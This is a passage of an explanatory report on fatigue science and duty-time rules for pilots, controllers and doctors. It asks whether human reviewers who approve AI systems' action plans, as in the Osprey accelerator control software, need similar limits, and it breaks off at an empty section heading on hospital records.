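# Duty-Time Limits and Fatigue Rules in Safety-Critical Work, and Whether Reviewers of AI Plans Need Them

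## What is fatigue, and what do duty-time rules limit?

Duty-time limits cap how long a person may work in a job where mistakes can kill, or set how much rest the person must have between shifts. They apply to airline pilots, air traffic controllers and medical residents (doctors in specialist training). A related rule caps how many items some inspectors may check. Regulators adopted these rules because tired people miss things. The same concern now applies to plan reviewers, the people who in some settings must approve an artificial intelligence (AI) system's plan of action for software, laboratories or industrial equipment before the system carries it out. Whether plan reviewers need comparable limits depends first on what fatigue is and which part of it each rule can address.

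A reviewer in the control room of a regional power grid might be nine hours into a shift at 4 a.m. when an AI system proposes to switch off a transmission line for an urgent repair and divide its load between two neighbouring lines. The plan has fourteen steps. Step nine sends half of the load through a circuit breaker that a maintenance crew locked open the previous afternoon. The crew recorded this in the shift log, which the AI system could not access. A rested reviewer might remember the entry, but a tired one may find that step nine looks much like the other steps and approve the plan. The system then acts within seconds, and the whole load falls on one line, which overloads and disconnects. This is a miss, a flawed or dangerous item that the reviewer lets through. In a hospital, a miss might be an overnight change to the medication-ordering system that turns off an allergy warning.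 A tired reviewer can also reject a sound plan because it is too much effort to follow.

### The four sources of fatigue

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, defines fatigue as "a physiological state of reduced mental or physical performance capability". This is the standard definition in aviation, and it appears in the *Fatigue Management Guide for Air Traffic Service Providers* (2016), which ICAO wrote with IFATCA and CANSO, the international bodies for controllers and their employers. The causes of fatigue are sleep loss, long wakefulness, circadian phase (the point a person has reached in the body's daily cycle) and workload, and it can impair alertness and the ability to do safety-related work. A scientific panel on controller fatigue convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used the same wording in *Assessing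 Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*.

By this definition, fatigue concerns what a person can do, and how tired the person feels is poor evidence of it. According to the FAA's *Basics of Aviation Fatigue* (2010), people are often sleepier than they report, and lively surroundings can hide the sleepiness from them. Fatigue can also affect people who don't operate the controls. The *Fatigue Management* page of the UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, includes supervisors and managers among those it can affect, and a plan reviewer's work resembles theirs.

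Suppose the grid reviewer slept for five hours, got up at 10 a.m. and has been reading plans without a break since 1.30 a.m. All four sources of fatigue are then present at once.

The first cause of fatigue that ICAO lists is lost sleep. Most healthy adults need between seven and nine hours a night, so this reviewer was already short of sleep when the shift began. Several short nights in a row build up a sleep debt that one long lie-in may not clear. The debt can grow even when every shift is modest in length, if the breaks between shifts are too short or fall at hours when the person cannot sleep.

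The pressure to sleep builds from the moment of waking, and only sleep relieves it. At 4 a.m. the reviewer has been on duty for nine hours but awake for eighteen. Employers record hours on duty but usually not hours awake.

The reviewer's body clock would contribute to fatigue even after a perfect day's sleep. The circadian low is the period in the early morning when the body clock most strongly promotes sleep and people are least able to do mental or physical work. ICAO, IFATCA and CANSO place it at roughly 2 to 6 a.m. for a person on a normal schedule; the FAA gives a narrower window of 3 to 5 a.m. and adds a weaker dip in the afternoon. Daylight keeps night workers' body clocks largely on their usual schedule. Badly timed work also causes lost sleep, because the clock strongly promotes waking in the late morning, which cuts short many people's sleep after a night shift, and again in the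 hours before normal bedtime, which makes it hard to fall asleep early before a dawn start.

Workload is the least well understood of the four sources of fatigue. It includes time on task, which is unbroken time spent on the safety-critical task. The duty period runs from reporting for work to being released, including breaks. The reviewer's duty period so far is nine hours, and the current time on task is two and a half. Heavy work can exceed what a tired person can handle. Very light work is also a problem because boredom removes the stimulation that was holding off sleepiness. Plan review could easily produce both in one night, with three empty hours followed by six urgent proposals. ICAO, IFATCA and CANSO concede that workload has no agreed measure and that few studies have looked at how it combines with the other sources.

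The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A fifteen-minute break from the screen relieves the fatigue caused by time on task, but the reviewer returns still eighteen hours awake, short of sleep and in the circadian low.

### Sleep inertia

A person can also be impaired in the first minute of duty. Many organisations cover the night with on-call staff, who sleep until they are needed. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) describes sleep inertia, commonly known as grogginess, as an unavoidable period after waking in which thinking, physical performance and alertness are worse. It is most severe at the moment of waking and then fades. Some studies find normal performance within minutes, while others find effects up to two hours later. It is worse after waking from deep sleep, after waking in the small hours,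 and in people who were already short of sleep. A reviewer woken by a call at 3 a.m. may well meet all of these conditions.

A cap on duty hours does not help here, since the reviewer has only just started work. What helps is delay, or a second person. Among the measures that Kovac and colleagues set out are these:

- a wait of 30 minutes between waking and starting work, at least for calls that are not urgent
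- staggered naps, so that one member of the team is always awake to take critical tasks
- checklists and double-checking, where the work cannot wait

For naps taken during a shift, ICAO, IFATCA and CANSO suggest a shorter pause of at least 10 to 15 minutes before a person resumes safety-related duties. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier work on caffeine, bright light and face washing after waking, and found limited evidence that any of them clears sleep inertia within 15 minutes. Firefighters have to dress and travel before they start work, but a reviewer with a laptop beside the bed could approve a plan less than 15 minutes after waking.

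The nearest existing parallel may be the sleeping occupant of an automated car who has to wake and take the wheel. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* mentions guidelines now in development for such takeovers in cars and aviation. According to *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners' Sleep, Relationship Quality*, on-call workers sleep worse even on nights without a call, partly because they do not know whether one will come and partly because they worry about missing it.

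### What each kind of rule limits

Duty-time rules limit things an employer can count, such as hours, nights or items, rather than fatigue itself, so they address some sources of fatigue better than others. ICAO requires every state to set most of the limits below for its air traffic controllers. The exceptions are the night restriction, which ICAO covers only through a general duty to take the body clock into account, and the volume cap, which it does not list.

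| Kind of rule | What it sets | Source it mainly addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty cap | Longest permitted duty period | Hours awake | Time awake before reporting for work |
| Minimum rest | Shortest interval between one duty period and the next | Lost sleep | Whether the interval falls when the person can sleep |
| Night restriction | Length or number of duties that run through the circadian low | Body-clock phase | Fatigue from long or busy day shifts |
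| Cumulative cap | Total hours in a week or month, or working days in a row | Sleep debt over many days | A single very bad night |
| Break within a shift | Longest time on task and shortest pause after it | Workload and time on task | Sleep debt and hour of the night |
| Volume cap | Number of items a person may check in a period | Workload | Size and difficulty of each item |

The rules depend on one another. If a regulator allowed 12 hours of duty and required 10 hours of rest, an employer could lawfully start a shift every 22 hours. Each shift would start two hours earlier in the day than the last, moving the worker from mornings to nights within a week. Only a night restriction or a cumulative cap would stop this. An hour's journey each way and an hour and a half for meals and washing would also reduce the 10 hours of rest to six and a half hours for sleep. A minimum-rest rule gives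 workers time to sleep, but they still have to use it, which is why ICAO, IFATCA and CANSO treat fatigue as a responsibility that regulators, employers and staff share.

Breaks within a shift carry their own risk. Somebody else has to take over, and a detail such as the locked breaker can be lost in any handover (the transfer of a task and the knowledge it requires). According to the guide, fewer handovers may carry less risk overall in some operations.

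A volume cap limits how many plans a reviewer can approve in a shift. A limit on hours does not, so one reviewer may approve 30 plans and another 300. A cap of 40 plans in eight hours allows an average of 12 minutes per plan, but a reviewer could still comply by finishing all 40 in the first two hours, at three minutes each. To prevent rushing, the cap has to shrink in proportion to the time actually worked.

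A rule in the table is a prescriptive limit if it sets a fixed number that applies regardless of the person's state. The other approach is a fatigue risk management system (FRMS), in which an organisation monitors fatigue among its staff and adjusts schedules accordingly, within limits that it proposes and the regulator approves. According to the *FRMS white paper* (2025) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, states must keep prescriptive limits whether or not they also permit an FRMS.

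### What a plan reviewer does

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, fairly clearly described the idea of separating planning, judging and doing. *The Open Agency Model* argues against handing large tasks to a single AI system that both plans and acts. In the alternative design, some AI systems generate a range of proposals, others criticise them and help with the selection, and others carry out the chosen plan within a schedule and a budget. Drexler's follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, leaves the choice to people, with AI systems evaluating and explaining the options. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the arrangement to an ordinary institution, where a planning team draws up alternatives, a decision-maker chooses and an operating unit does the work.

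A plan reviewer must approve, reject or amend an AI system's proposed course of action before it is carried out. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes a working example, software that runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. An operator types a request in ordinary language. Before using any tools, the system selects the relevant ones and writes a complete plan, including which steps need the output of others. If plan review is on, the system then pauses so the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Operators can turn plan review on and off with a short typed command, but policy requires explicit human approval for anything that writes to the accelerator's control system.

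Other fields use a similar human-approval checkpoint. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a planning mode for programming, in which one AI component studies the code and writes a plan, the user approves it, and the main agent then makes the changes. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval for any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. The design also calls for a justification that the decision-maker can trace to the data.

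Reviewing a plan of this sort takes time and sustained reading. The reviewer has to follow the steps and their dependencies, weigh the evaluating component's report, and compare both with information that neither component had, such as the shift log. This comparison is the hardest part to delegate and probably the easiest to skip when tired. A commenter on Drexler's essay pointed out that a proposal for any advanced task would run to at least kilobytes of text, and that people can evaluate only a limited amount.

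Whether anyone must review AI plans at 4 a.m. depends on the work. Drexler's examples are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug, and most approvals in such projects could wait until morning. Operators can't wait that long to respond to a grid disturbance or an accelerator fault, both of which Hellert and colleagues name as cases that require action under tight time constraints. Hospitals also operate through the night. The AI components add some pressure because they can produce plans at any hour, and an unexpected result halfway through an approved plan may require a new plan and a new approval immediately.

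An organisation in this position can staff a night shift, whose reviewers will work through the circadian low. It can keep reviewers on call, who will sometimes decide within minutes of waking. It can also leave anything non-urgent for the day shift, because Osprey can resume a paused plan later without losing its place, but the day reviewers will then start the morning with a queue.

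## How much does sleep loss impair performance, and how fast does the impairment build up?

A plan reviewer on a night shift contends with both the growing number of hours since waking and the approach of the circadian low. The two-process model, a major framework in sleep science, represents both on one scale. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, traces the model to experiments at the University of Zurich in which rats slept more deeply the longer researchers had kept them awake. A later experiment showed how quickly people's need for sleep fades during sleep after 40.5 hours awake.

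### The two-process model

The first process is sleep pressure, which rises towards a ceiling while a person is awake and decays during sleep. The second is the daily rhythm of the body clock. *Mathematical models for sleep-wake dynamics* (2013) sets out the equations. On a scale where 0 means no sleep pressure and 1 is the ceiling, a person who wakes with pressure S₀ has, after t hours awake, a pressure of

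S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

and a person who falls asleep with pressure S₀ has, after t hours asleep, a pressure of

S(t) = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

The figures 18.2 and 4.2 are time constants in hours. Each is the time in which the pressure covers 63% of the remaining distance, either up to the ceiling or down to zero. Because the constant for sleep is so much shorter, eight hours in bed can make up for sixteen hours awake. The simplest form of the clock's drive for wakefulness is a wave that repeats every 24 hours:

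C(h) = 0.12 × sin(2π(h − 12)/24)

Here h is the time of day, and the drive is weakest at 6 a.m. These values follow Skeldon and Dijk's *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (2025). Subtracting C from S gives net sleepiness. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* also uses this approach.

Suppose two people sleep from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. every night, so they wake with a sleep pressure of about 0.1. One is at work at 3 p.m., after 8 hours awake. The other is still at work at 3 a.m., after 20 hours awake. A third person slept through the day and woke at 7 p.m. with the same pressure, so by 3 a.m. this person has also been awake for 8 hours.

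| | 3 p.m., awake 8 hours | 3 a.m., awake 20 hours | 3 a.m., awake 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep pressure (S) | 0.420 | 0.700 | 0.420 |
| Clock's drive for wakefulness (C) | +0.085 | −0.085 | −0.085 |
| Net sleepiness (S − C) | 0.335 | 0.785 | 0.505 |

The first two people differ by 0.45, of which 0.28 comes from twelve extra hours awake and 0.17 from the time of day. The third column shows what a full sleep during the day before a night shift could achieve, although few night workers get one. The scale measures sleepiness rather than errors, so the person at 0.785 will not necessarily make 2.3 times as many errors as the person at 0.335.

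The figures are also less certain than their three decimal places imply. The two time constants came from an experiment on eight people, and Borbély concedes that the curve for rising sleep pressure was at first assumed without data. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reviews 40 years of tests and keeps the core idea but corrects several details. The original model placed the body clock's strongest drive for wakefulness in the afternoon, but the drive peaks at about 10 p.m. in experiments that separate the clock's effect from that of hours awake by putting people on artificial days much longer or shorter than 24 hours. This late peak is why a person who has been up since dawn can feel fairly fresh late in the evening and much worse a few hours later.

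Dijk's second correction matters more for night work. The body clock has little effect on a person who woke recently and a large effect on one who has been awake for a long time, so the two processes do not simply add up. On a test of matching digits to symbols at 6 a.m., people performed fairly well if they had been awake for only 5 to 10 hours and very badly if they had been awake for 20 to 25. The table therefore probably makes the second person look too alert and the third too sleepy. The correction also strengthens the case for a nap before a night shift. Dijk reports that such naps have improved performance in simulated night work.

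### Several short nights in a row

Sleeping too little for a week or two is more common than staying up until 3 a.m. In the model, if someone sleeps only 4 hours a night, sleep pressure at bedtime reaches 0.70 at the end of the first 20-hour day and 0.76 at the end of the second, then hardly changes. It levels off within days because each hour of sleep reduces pressure more when the pressure is higher. One 8-hour night should then bring it down to about 0.11, close to normal.

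The best-known laboratory experiment on short sleep contradicted this. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005) describe it in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*. Their group studied healthy young adults in a laboratory for 20 days. After a few normal nights, 13 people spent 4 hours in bed each night for 14 nights, 13 spent 6 hours, and a control group of 8 people spent 8 hours. Every two hours during the day, they took the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), a 10-minute test in which a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears. A response that takes half a second or longer counts as a lapse.

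Lapses stayed rare in the control group. In the other two groups they increased daily for the whole fortnight, fastest in the group with 4 hours in bed, with no sign of the balance that the model predicts. By the end, the 4-hour group was lapsing almost as often as a separate group of 13 men had lapsed in the daytime during 88 hours without sleep. A fortnight of short nights can therefore leave a reviewer in a similar state to someone who has been up for three nights, whom most people would not allow to approve anything.

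Van Dongen and Dinges discuss two ways to repair the model. One drops the ceiling and counts extra time awake as a debt that accumulates from day to day. Across the two-week and 88-hour experiments combined, lapses rose almost linearly with the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. By that count, someone who sleeps 6 hours a night accumulates about 2 hours of extra time awake each day, or 30 hours in two weeks. The other repair assumes that long-term short sleep makes a person more sensitive to each further loss. The data did not show which is right.

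A second experiment from the same period had partly different results. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003) studied 66 people with commercial driving licences, aged 24 to 62, who spent 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed each night for a week. The 3-hour group got steadily worse. In the 5-hour and 7-hour groups, reactions slowed and then seemed to level off, which the researchers interpreted as the brain adapting by working at a lower capacity. They estimated that people need at least about 4 hours of sleep a night for their performance to level off in this way.

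The plateau may be an effect of stopping after seven days. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compares groups with 5 and 6.5 hours in bed over a longer period. In the first week, lapses increased at the same rate in both groups, so a one-week study would have found no difference between them. In the second week, the rate more than doubled in the 5-hour group and stayed about the same in the 6.5-hour group.

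Brain recordings help to explain why the original model missed this. It used slow-wave activity, the slow electrical waves of deep sleep, to measure sleep pressure. According to Dijk, a week of 6 hours in bed per night raises slow-wave activity by only about 6%, against about 40% after a single night without sleep, and the rise levels off within days, as the equations predict. Waking performance still keeps getting worse. The equations appear to describe the depth of sleep well, but short nights take away more than deep sleep.

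### Recovery

People recover quickly from one long spell awake. After the 88 hours without sleep, two nights with 7 hours in bed brought lapses almost back to their starting level. Another group in that experiment napped for two hours every 12 hours, and their lapses increased only slightly over the 88 hours, apart from sleep inertia after each nap.

Recovery from a series of short nights is slower. After the week of restriction, Belenky and colleagues gave all their participants three nights with 8 hours in bed. The 3-hour group improved sharply after the first night but then stayed below its starting level. The 5-hour group showed no significant recovery. Even the 7-hour group, which had lost only an hour in bed each night, reacted more slowly on the second and third recovery days than before the experiment. The 9-hour group followed the same routine and did not slow down, which makes boredom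 after ten days in a laboratory a less likely explanation. In the two-week experiment, two nights with 8 hours in bed were not enough for full recovery either, though Van Dongen and Dinges caution that a few unusually vulnerable people could have produced that average.

A weekend off may therefore be too short for full recovery from sleep loss, which supports the cumulative caps described earlier. It is less clear how many nights would be enough, because all of these experiments stopped testing before performance had returned to normal.

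### How well people judge their own state

People's ratings of their own sleepiness suggest that they often do not know these lapses are building up, so a reviewer may not know to ask for relief. In the two-week experiment, ratings rose when the short nights began, then increased only slightly, and did not reliably differ between people with 6 hours in bed and those with 4. Belenky and colleagues found higher ratings only in the 3-hour group. Those ratings returned to normal during the recovery days, but the lapses did not.

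In other experiments, participants were more aware of their sleepiness. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* cites a study in which felt sleepiness built up strongly from the second short night. *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* reports that average sleepiness ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.7 on a standard scale over a week of restricted sleep and returned to normal by the third day of recovery. The increase was clear in the morning but not in the evening.

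Because of that difference between morning and evening, sleep debt can go unnoticed at the start of a night shift. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* compares rested people with people on chronically short sleep. At the most favourable combination of body-clock phase and hours awake, both groups reacted in about 0.3 seconds, and the people short of sleep rated themselves slightly more alert. At the least favourable combination, their average reaction time was 2.6 seconds, against 0.6 for the rested group, with very large differences between individuals. Their alertness ratings were only about a third lower, at 29 against 42, although their reactions took more than four times as long. A reviewer who honestly reports feeling fine at 9 p.m. may therefore be badly impaired by 4 a.m.

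Coffee can make sleep-deprived people worse at judging their own impairment. *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* reports that sleepless participants in a driving simulator felt less impaired after drinking coffee, while their driving deteriorated further. However, *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a 2026 meta-analysis of military studies, estimates that caffeine improves performance on complex mental tasks under sleep loss by about half a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.93). Skeldon and Dijk explain that, in the two-process model, caffeine may raise the threshold at which a person falls asleep. It would then delay sleep without reducing the need for it.

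### Which abilities suffer most

The psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), in which people press a button when a light comes on, is very different from reading a fourteen-step plan. Researchers use it because it is sensitive to sleep loss and because people hardly improve at it with practice. For the same reasons, its results may overstate how much sleep loss harms other kinds of mental work.

Lo and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, tested a wider range of abilities. Thirty-six healthy young people spent one week with 6 hours in bed each night and another with 10, and stayed awake for about 40 hours after each week. Attention and alertness deteriorated most, while working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, deteriorated less. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*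 also reports the largest effect on simple attention, among several smartphone tests.

Results for more complex abilities are mixed. *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility*, a 2025 review of 17 studies, covers the ability to switch between tasks or rules. Eight studies found that this ability declined, six found impairment in other abilities, such as attention, but not in flexibility, and two found some improvement. Learning is more clearly affected. The meta-analyses in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* give an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations when people lose sleep before learning and 0.28 when they lose it afterwards. A tired reviewer who reads the shift log at the start of a night is in the first situation, where the effect is larger.

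Sleep deprivation does not always cause more lapses of attention. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, average reaction time rose from 286 to 316 milliseconds after sleep deprivation, but the number of lapses did not change.

Practice may hide some of the harm that sleep loss does to reasoning. Participants in the two-week experiment also did timed addition and subtraction. Those with 4 hours in bed performed at a roughly steady level for 14 days, while the rested control group improved steadily as people learned the task. Without the control group, the results would have suggested that short sleep does not harm arithmetic. The short sleepers did not catch up after two nights of recovery.

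Reviewing a plan takes sustained attention to work through the steps in order, and memory and reasoning to see that one of them conflicts with a locked breaker. The laboratory results give good grounds to expect that sustained attention will fail sooner. They are weaker evidence about whether a tired reviewer would catch the dangerous step. Answering that question requires studies of error detection.

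### The comparison with alcohol

Safety campaigns often compare sleep loss to drunkenness. An early experiment by Dawson and colleagues, cited in *Does our sleep debt affect patients’ safety?*, compared people's psychomotor functions during sleep deprivation and after drinking. *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults* states the result in its usual form, that the loss of motor performance is equivalent to a blood alcohol content of 0.05 to 0.1%, a range that includes England's legal driving limit of 0.08%.

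Tests on real roads support a figure in this range. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* reports experiments in which a night without sleep increased a car's weaving within its lane by an average of 4.2 centimetres. Based on an earlier study of weaving at known doses of alcohol, the paper estimates that this increase matches a blood alcohol level of about 0.08%, with uncertainty extending beyond 0.1%. The researchers stopped many of the drives early because the drivers were too tired to continue, so the average may understate the danger.

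The method finds the dose of alcohol that produces the same score as sleep loss on one measure. The result is a useful argument for having limits at all, because it shows that a sleepless night can harm that skill as much as an amount of alcohol that the law already treats as dangerous. It does not show that tired and drunk people are impaired in the same way, and another skill would give a different dose. In the simulator results mentioned above, sleep loss did about 1.6 times as much harm as alcohol to the overall driving score. It did about five times as much harm to reaction time, a delay of 0.63 seconds against 0.12, so no single blood alcohol level could represent both effects.

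The comparison with alcohol is even weaker for plan review. The figures come from tests of steering, braking and hand-eye coordination, and sleep loss affects attention more than working memory. We have no good reason to assume that the dose of alcohol that matches sleep loss for steering would also match it for judging a plan. Someone who has been awake for 20 hours is also usually near the circadian low, so part of the apparent effect of long wakefulness is due to the time of day. An employer could not safely base a limit for reviewers on a conversion from hours awake to number of drinks.

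### Individual differences

Every figure so far is an average, and people differ greatly. Van Dongen and Dinges report an experiment in which the same people stayed awake for 36 hours on two occasions, two to four weeks apart, each after a week with 12 hours in bed a night to clear any sleep debt. One participant had only a small dip in performance in the early morning, while another had many lapses at every hour past a normal waking day. Both showed the same pattern the second time. Consistent differences between people explained 67.5% of the variation in lapses.

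The researchers then repeated the test after a week with only 6 hours in bed a night. A person's lapses during the 36 hours depended less on that week of short nights than on whether they were one of the vulnerable people. Vulnerability does not depend simply on age. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* (2025) finds large differences among younger adults. It also finds that younger and older people differ widely in signs of falling asleep but only slightly on most other measures.

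Employers have no easy way to identify people who resist sleep loss and select them for night review. Performance when rested explained less than a quarter of the differences between people during sleep loss. Testing people after a night without sleep would reveal more, but only about the task tested. Van Dongen and Dinges's group found that ranking people by impairment gave a different order on the PVT than on other tests, so someone who still reacts quickly at 4 a.m. may be poor at following a plan.

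## Does sleep loss make people miss errors?

The grid reviewer can miss several kinds of error. They might press "approve" when they meant to reject, and not notice in time to cancel. They might stick with a judgment made an hour earlier after an approved plan starts to go wrong. Or they might overlook a fault in the AI system's plan, such as the locked breaker in step nine. Sleep laboratories have studied how people notice their own slips and how they revise judgments. The best evidence on finding faults in other people's work comes from radiologists who read scans at night.

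### Noticing one's own slips

The brain responds to a slip before the person is aware of it. Researchers record this response with electrodes on the scalp, usually during a fast and slightly confusing task. In the flanker task, for example, people report which way a central arrow points while ignoring the arrows on either side, and they make more mistakes when the side arrows point the other way.

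*The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) describes two brain signals that follow a wrong answer. The error-related negativity is a dip in voltage about a tenth of a second later, and it appears whether or not the person realises they made a mistake. The error positivity is a rise in voltage 200 to 400 milliseconds after the answer. It is larger, or appears only, when the person knows the answer was wrong. Researchers therefore treat the first as a sign of unconscious error detection and the second as a sign of awareness.

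The review covers three early experiments on these signals. Scheffers and colleagues (1999) found a smaller error-related negativity during a long period awake, in both a visual task and a memory task. Tsai and colleagues (2005) found that after sleep deprivation, both signals shrank and people did worse on the trial just after a mistake. Hsieh and colleagues (2007) let 16 people correct their mistakes. After 24 hours without sleep, they corrected a smaller share on the confusing trials, though just as quickly.

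In the review, six of ten studies found a smaller error-related negativity after sleep loss, and five of nine found a smaller error positivity. Both signals were also smaller when Boardman and colleagues pooled the seven studies with usable data. However, none of the studies asked people to report their mistakes as they made them. A smaller average signal could mean awareness came at more variable times rather than less often.

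Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024) measured awareness directly in *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*. Fourteen people did an error-awareness task after total sleep deprivation, and neither their awareness of errors nor their brain signals changed. Another 27 people did the task after a period of restricted sleep. They noticed fewer of their errors, took longer to notice them and had a smaller error positivity.

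Surprisingly, short nights did more harm than no sleep at all. The total-deprivation group was so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. According to the earlier review, asking people to report mistakes may also make them pay closer attention, which could hide some of the harm. If the result holds, a reviewer may be less likely to catch a slip after two weeks of short nights than after one night without sleep, which would strengthen the case for cumulative caps.

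Motivation may account for part of the effect. In another of the reviewed experiments, sleep loss shrank the error-related negativity only in people who were not being paid for good performance. The brain signals can also change while performance stays normal. *Subtle Effects of Sleepiness on Electrocortical Indices of Attentional Resources* tested 17 young women after 3 and 20 hours awake. Sleepiness alone had almost no effect on their speed or error rates, but their brain responses showed slightly weaker attention and monitoring. *Errors and Action Monitoring* describes a similar experiment in which the error signal weakened even on easy trials, where people made no more mistakes than before.

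*Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1* (Chmiel and Nadobnik, 2026), a review of 82 studies of total sleep deprivation, found this mismatch repeatedly. The brain's early responses to sights and sounds often stayed fairly normal, while the later responses, which evaluate that input, became slower and usually weaker. Most participants were healthy young adults in small samples. Chmiel and Nadobnik think these changes may come before any visible decline, but a weaker brain response doesn't show that someone missed an error.

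Confidence is not a reliable guide either. Boardman and colleagues' review includes two experiments in which people short of sleep were more confident in their wrong answers. In a third, 13 men made medical decisions during 42 hours awake, and their confidence came to match their accuracy less closely. Two other experiments found no change in this match. The evidence is mixed, but it gives an employer little reason to let a tired reviewer skip a second check because they feel sure. An "Are you sure?" message has the same weakness, because it relies on the person who made the slip to notice it.

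### Revising a judgment

Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback Blunting*, tested how well people adjust their decisions when circumstances change. They kept 26 adults aged 22 to 40 in a laboratory for six days and nights, and 13 of them went without sleep for 62 hours. Participants learned by trial and error which items on a screen to respond to and which to ignore, with feedback after each choice. The researchers then reversed the rule without telling the participants, so that previously correct responses became wrong.

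The sleep-deprived group had trouble learning the original rule and far more trouble adapting to the reversal. Their skin conductance, a measure of emotional response, also changed less in response to feedback. The researchers called this feedback blunting. A sleep-deprived person may register that a choice was wrong, but the information has less effect on the next choice.

The same people did not get significantly worse at searching their working memory. They had the usual lapses of attention, but these did not explain their difficulty with the reversal. Later work supports this: when researchers hid part of the information from rested people to imitate lapses, they did not show the same pattern of mistakes.

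*Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, however, suggests that reduced vigilance may partly explain why sleep-deprived people make poorer use of negative feedback. It reports this effect as early as 8 hours into a period of sleep deprivation. The earlier onset matters because few reviewers would ever stay awake for 62 hours, which is far longer than an ordinary night shift.

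Restricted sleep may have a more selective effect. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (2025) found that people short of sleep still responded to rewards but seemed to put less effort into combining feedback over several trials. The paper calls this "reward-chasing". If the latest step of a plan went well, a reviewer short of sleep might be reassured and give too little weight to a slow drift in the readings over the previous hour.

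A short sleep may not be enough to restore good judgment. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026), 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then spent 3 hours in bed. Reaction time recovered sooner than accuracy. After the short sleep, people still responded too early, or when they should have held back, more often than before the experiment. All the measures returned to normal after another night with 8 hours in bed. An on-call reviewer who has slept three hours could therefore seem quick enough and still be too ready to approve.

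### Keeping one's place

A reviewer reading a fourteen-step plan also has to remember which steps they have checked. Stepan, Altmann and Fenn (2020) studied this skill in *Effects of total sleep deprivation on procedural placekeeping*. Participants repeated a series of steps in a fixed order, with occasional interruptions. The screen did not show where they had stopped, so they had to remember which step came next. After a night without sleep, people skipped or repeated steps more often, and lapses of attention did not fully explain the increase.

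If a phone call interrupts the grid reviewer after step eight, they may resume the plan at step ten and never read about the breaker, however well they reason. Simple software could reduce this risk by recording each step as the reviewer checks it and returning to the first unchecked step after an interruption.

### Finding faults: radiologists after a night shift

Radiologists search images for faults that may not be there, much as plan reviewers search plans. In *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018) tested 12 radiologists (7 residents and 5 senior staff). Each read 20 bone X-rays at 4 p.m., near the end of a nine-hour day shift, and 20 at 8 a.m., an hour after the end of a nine-hour night shift. Fifteen of the 20 X-rays showed one fracture, which was moderately or very hard to see. A camera tracked the radiologists'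 eyes, and they had no time limit.

| Measure | Near the end of a day shift | After a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found, out of 180 | 124 | 108 |
| Fractures missed, out of 180 | 56 | 72 |
| False alarms, out of 60 normal readings | 4 | 7 |
| Average time per X-ray | 24.8 seconds | 35.9 seconds |
| Average number of points where the eyes rested | 65 | 105 |
| Average time before the eyes reached the fracture | 11.1 seconds | 14.9 seconds |
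| Average time spent looking at a fracture that the reader then missed | 0.69 seconds | 0.55 seconds |

The radiologists missed 31% of the fractures after a day's work and 40% after a night's work. Hanna and colleagues also used the readers' confidence ratings to calculate the area under the curve, a measure of how well a reader separates X-rays with fractures from those without. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect reading would score 1. After the night shift, the average fell from 0.926 to 0.806, and 11 of the 12 radiologists scored lower.

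Tired radiologists looked at more points and took longer to reach the fracture, but the extra time did not make up for the fatigue. When they missed a fracture, they had usually looked at it for some time, though for less time than when they missed one after a day shift. Part of the problem was therefore recognising the fracture, rather than looking in the right place. Residents slowed down more than senior staff, and the eye movements of tired senior radiologists resembled those of rested residents.

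The experiment was small, and three-quarters of its X-rays showed a fracture, far more than in ordinary practice. The radiologists also knew that the researchers were watching them, which may be why they took longer. Hanna and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of bowel scans, in which radiologists read the last five cases of the day 29% faster than the first five. They suspect that accuracy would drop further in a busy hospital, where a tired radiologist cannot slow down. The baseline readings also came from people who had already worked for eight hours, so the difference from a fully rested reader could be larger.

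### Finding faults: hospital records

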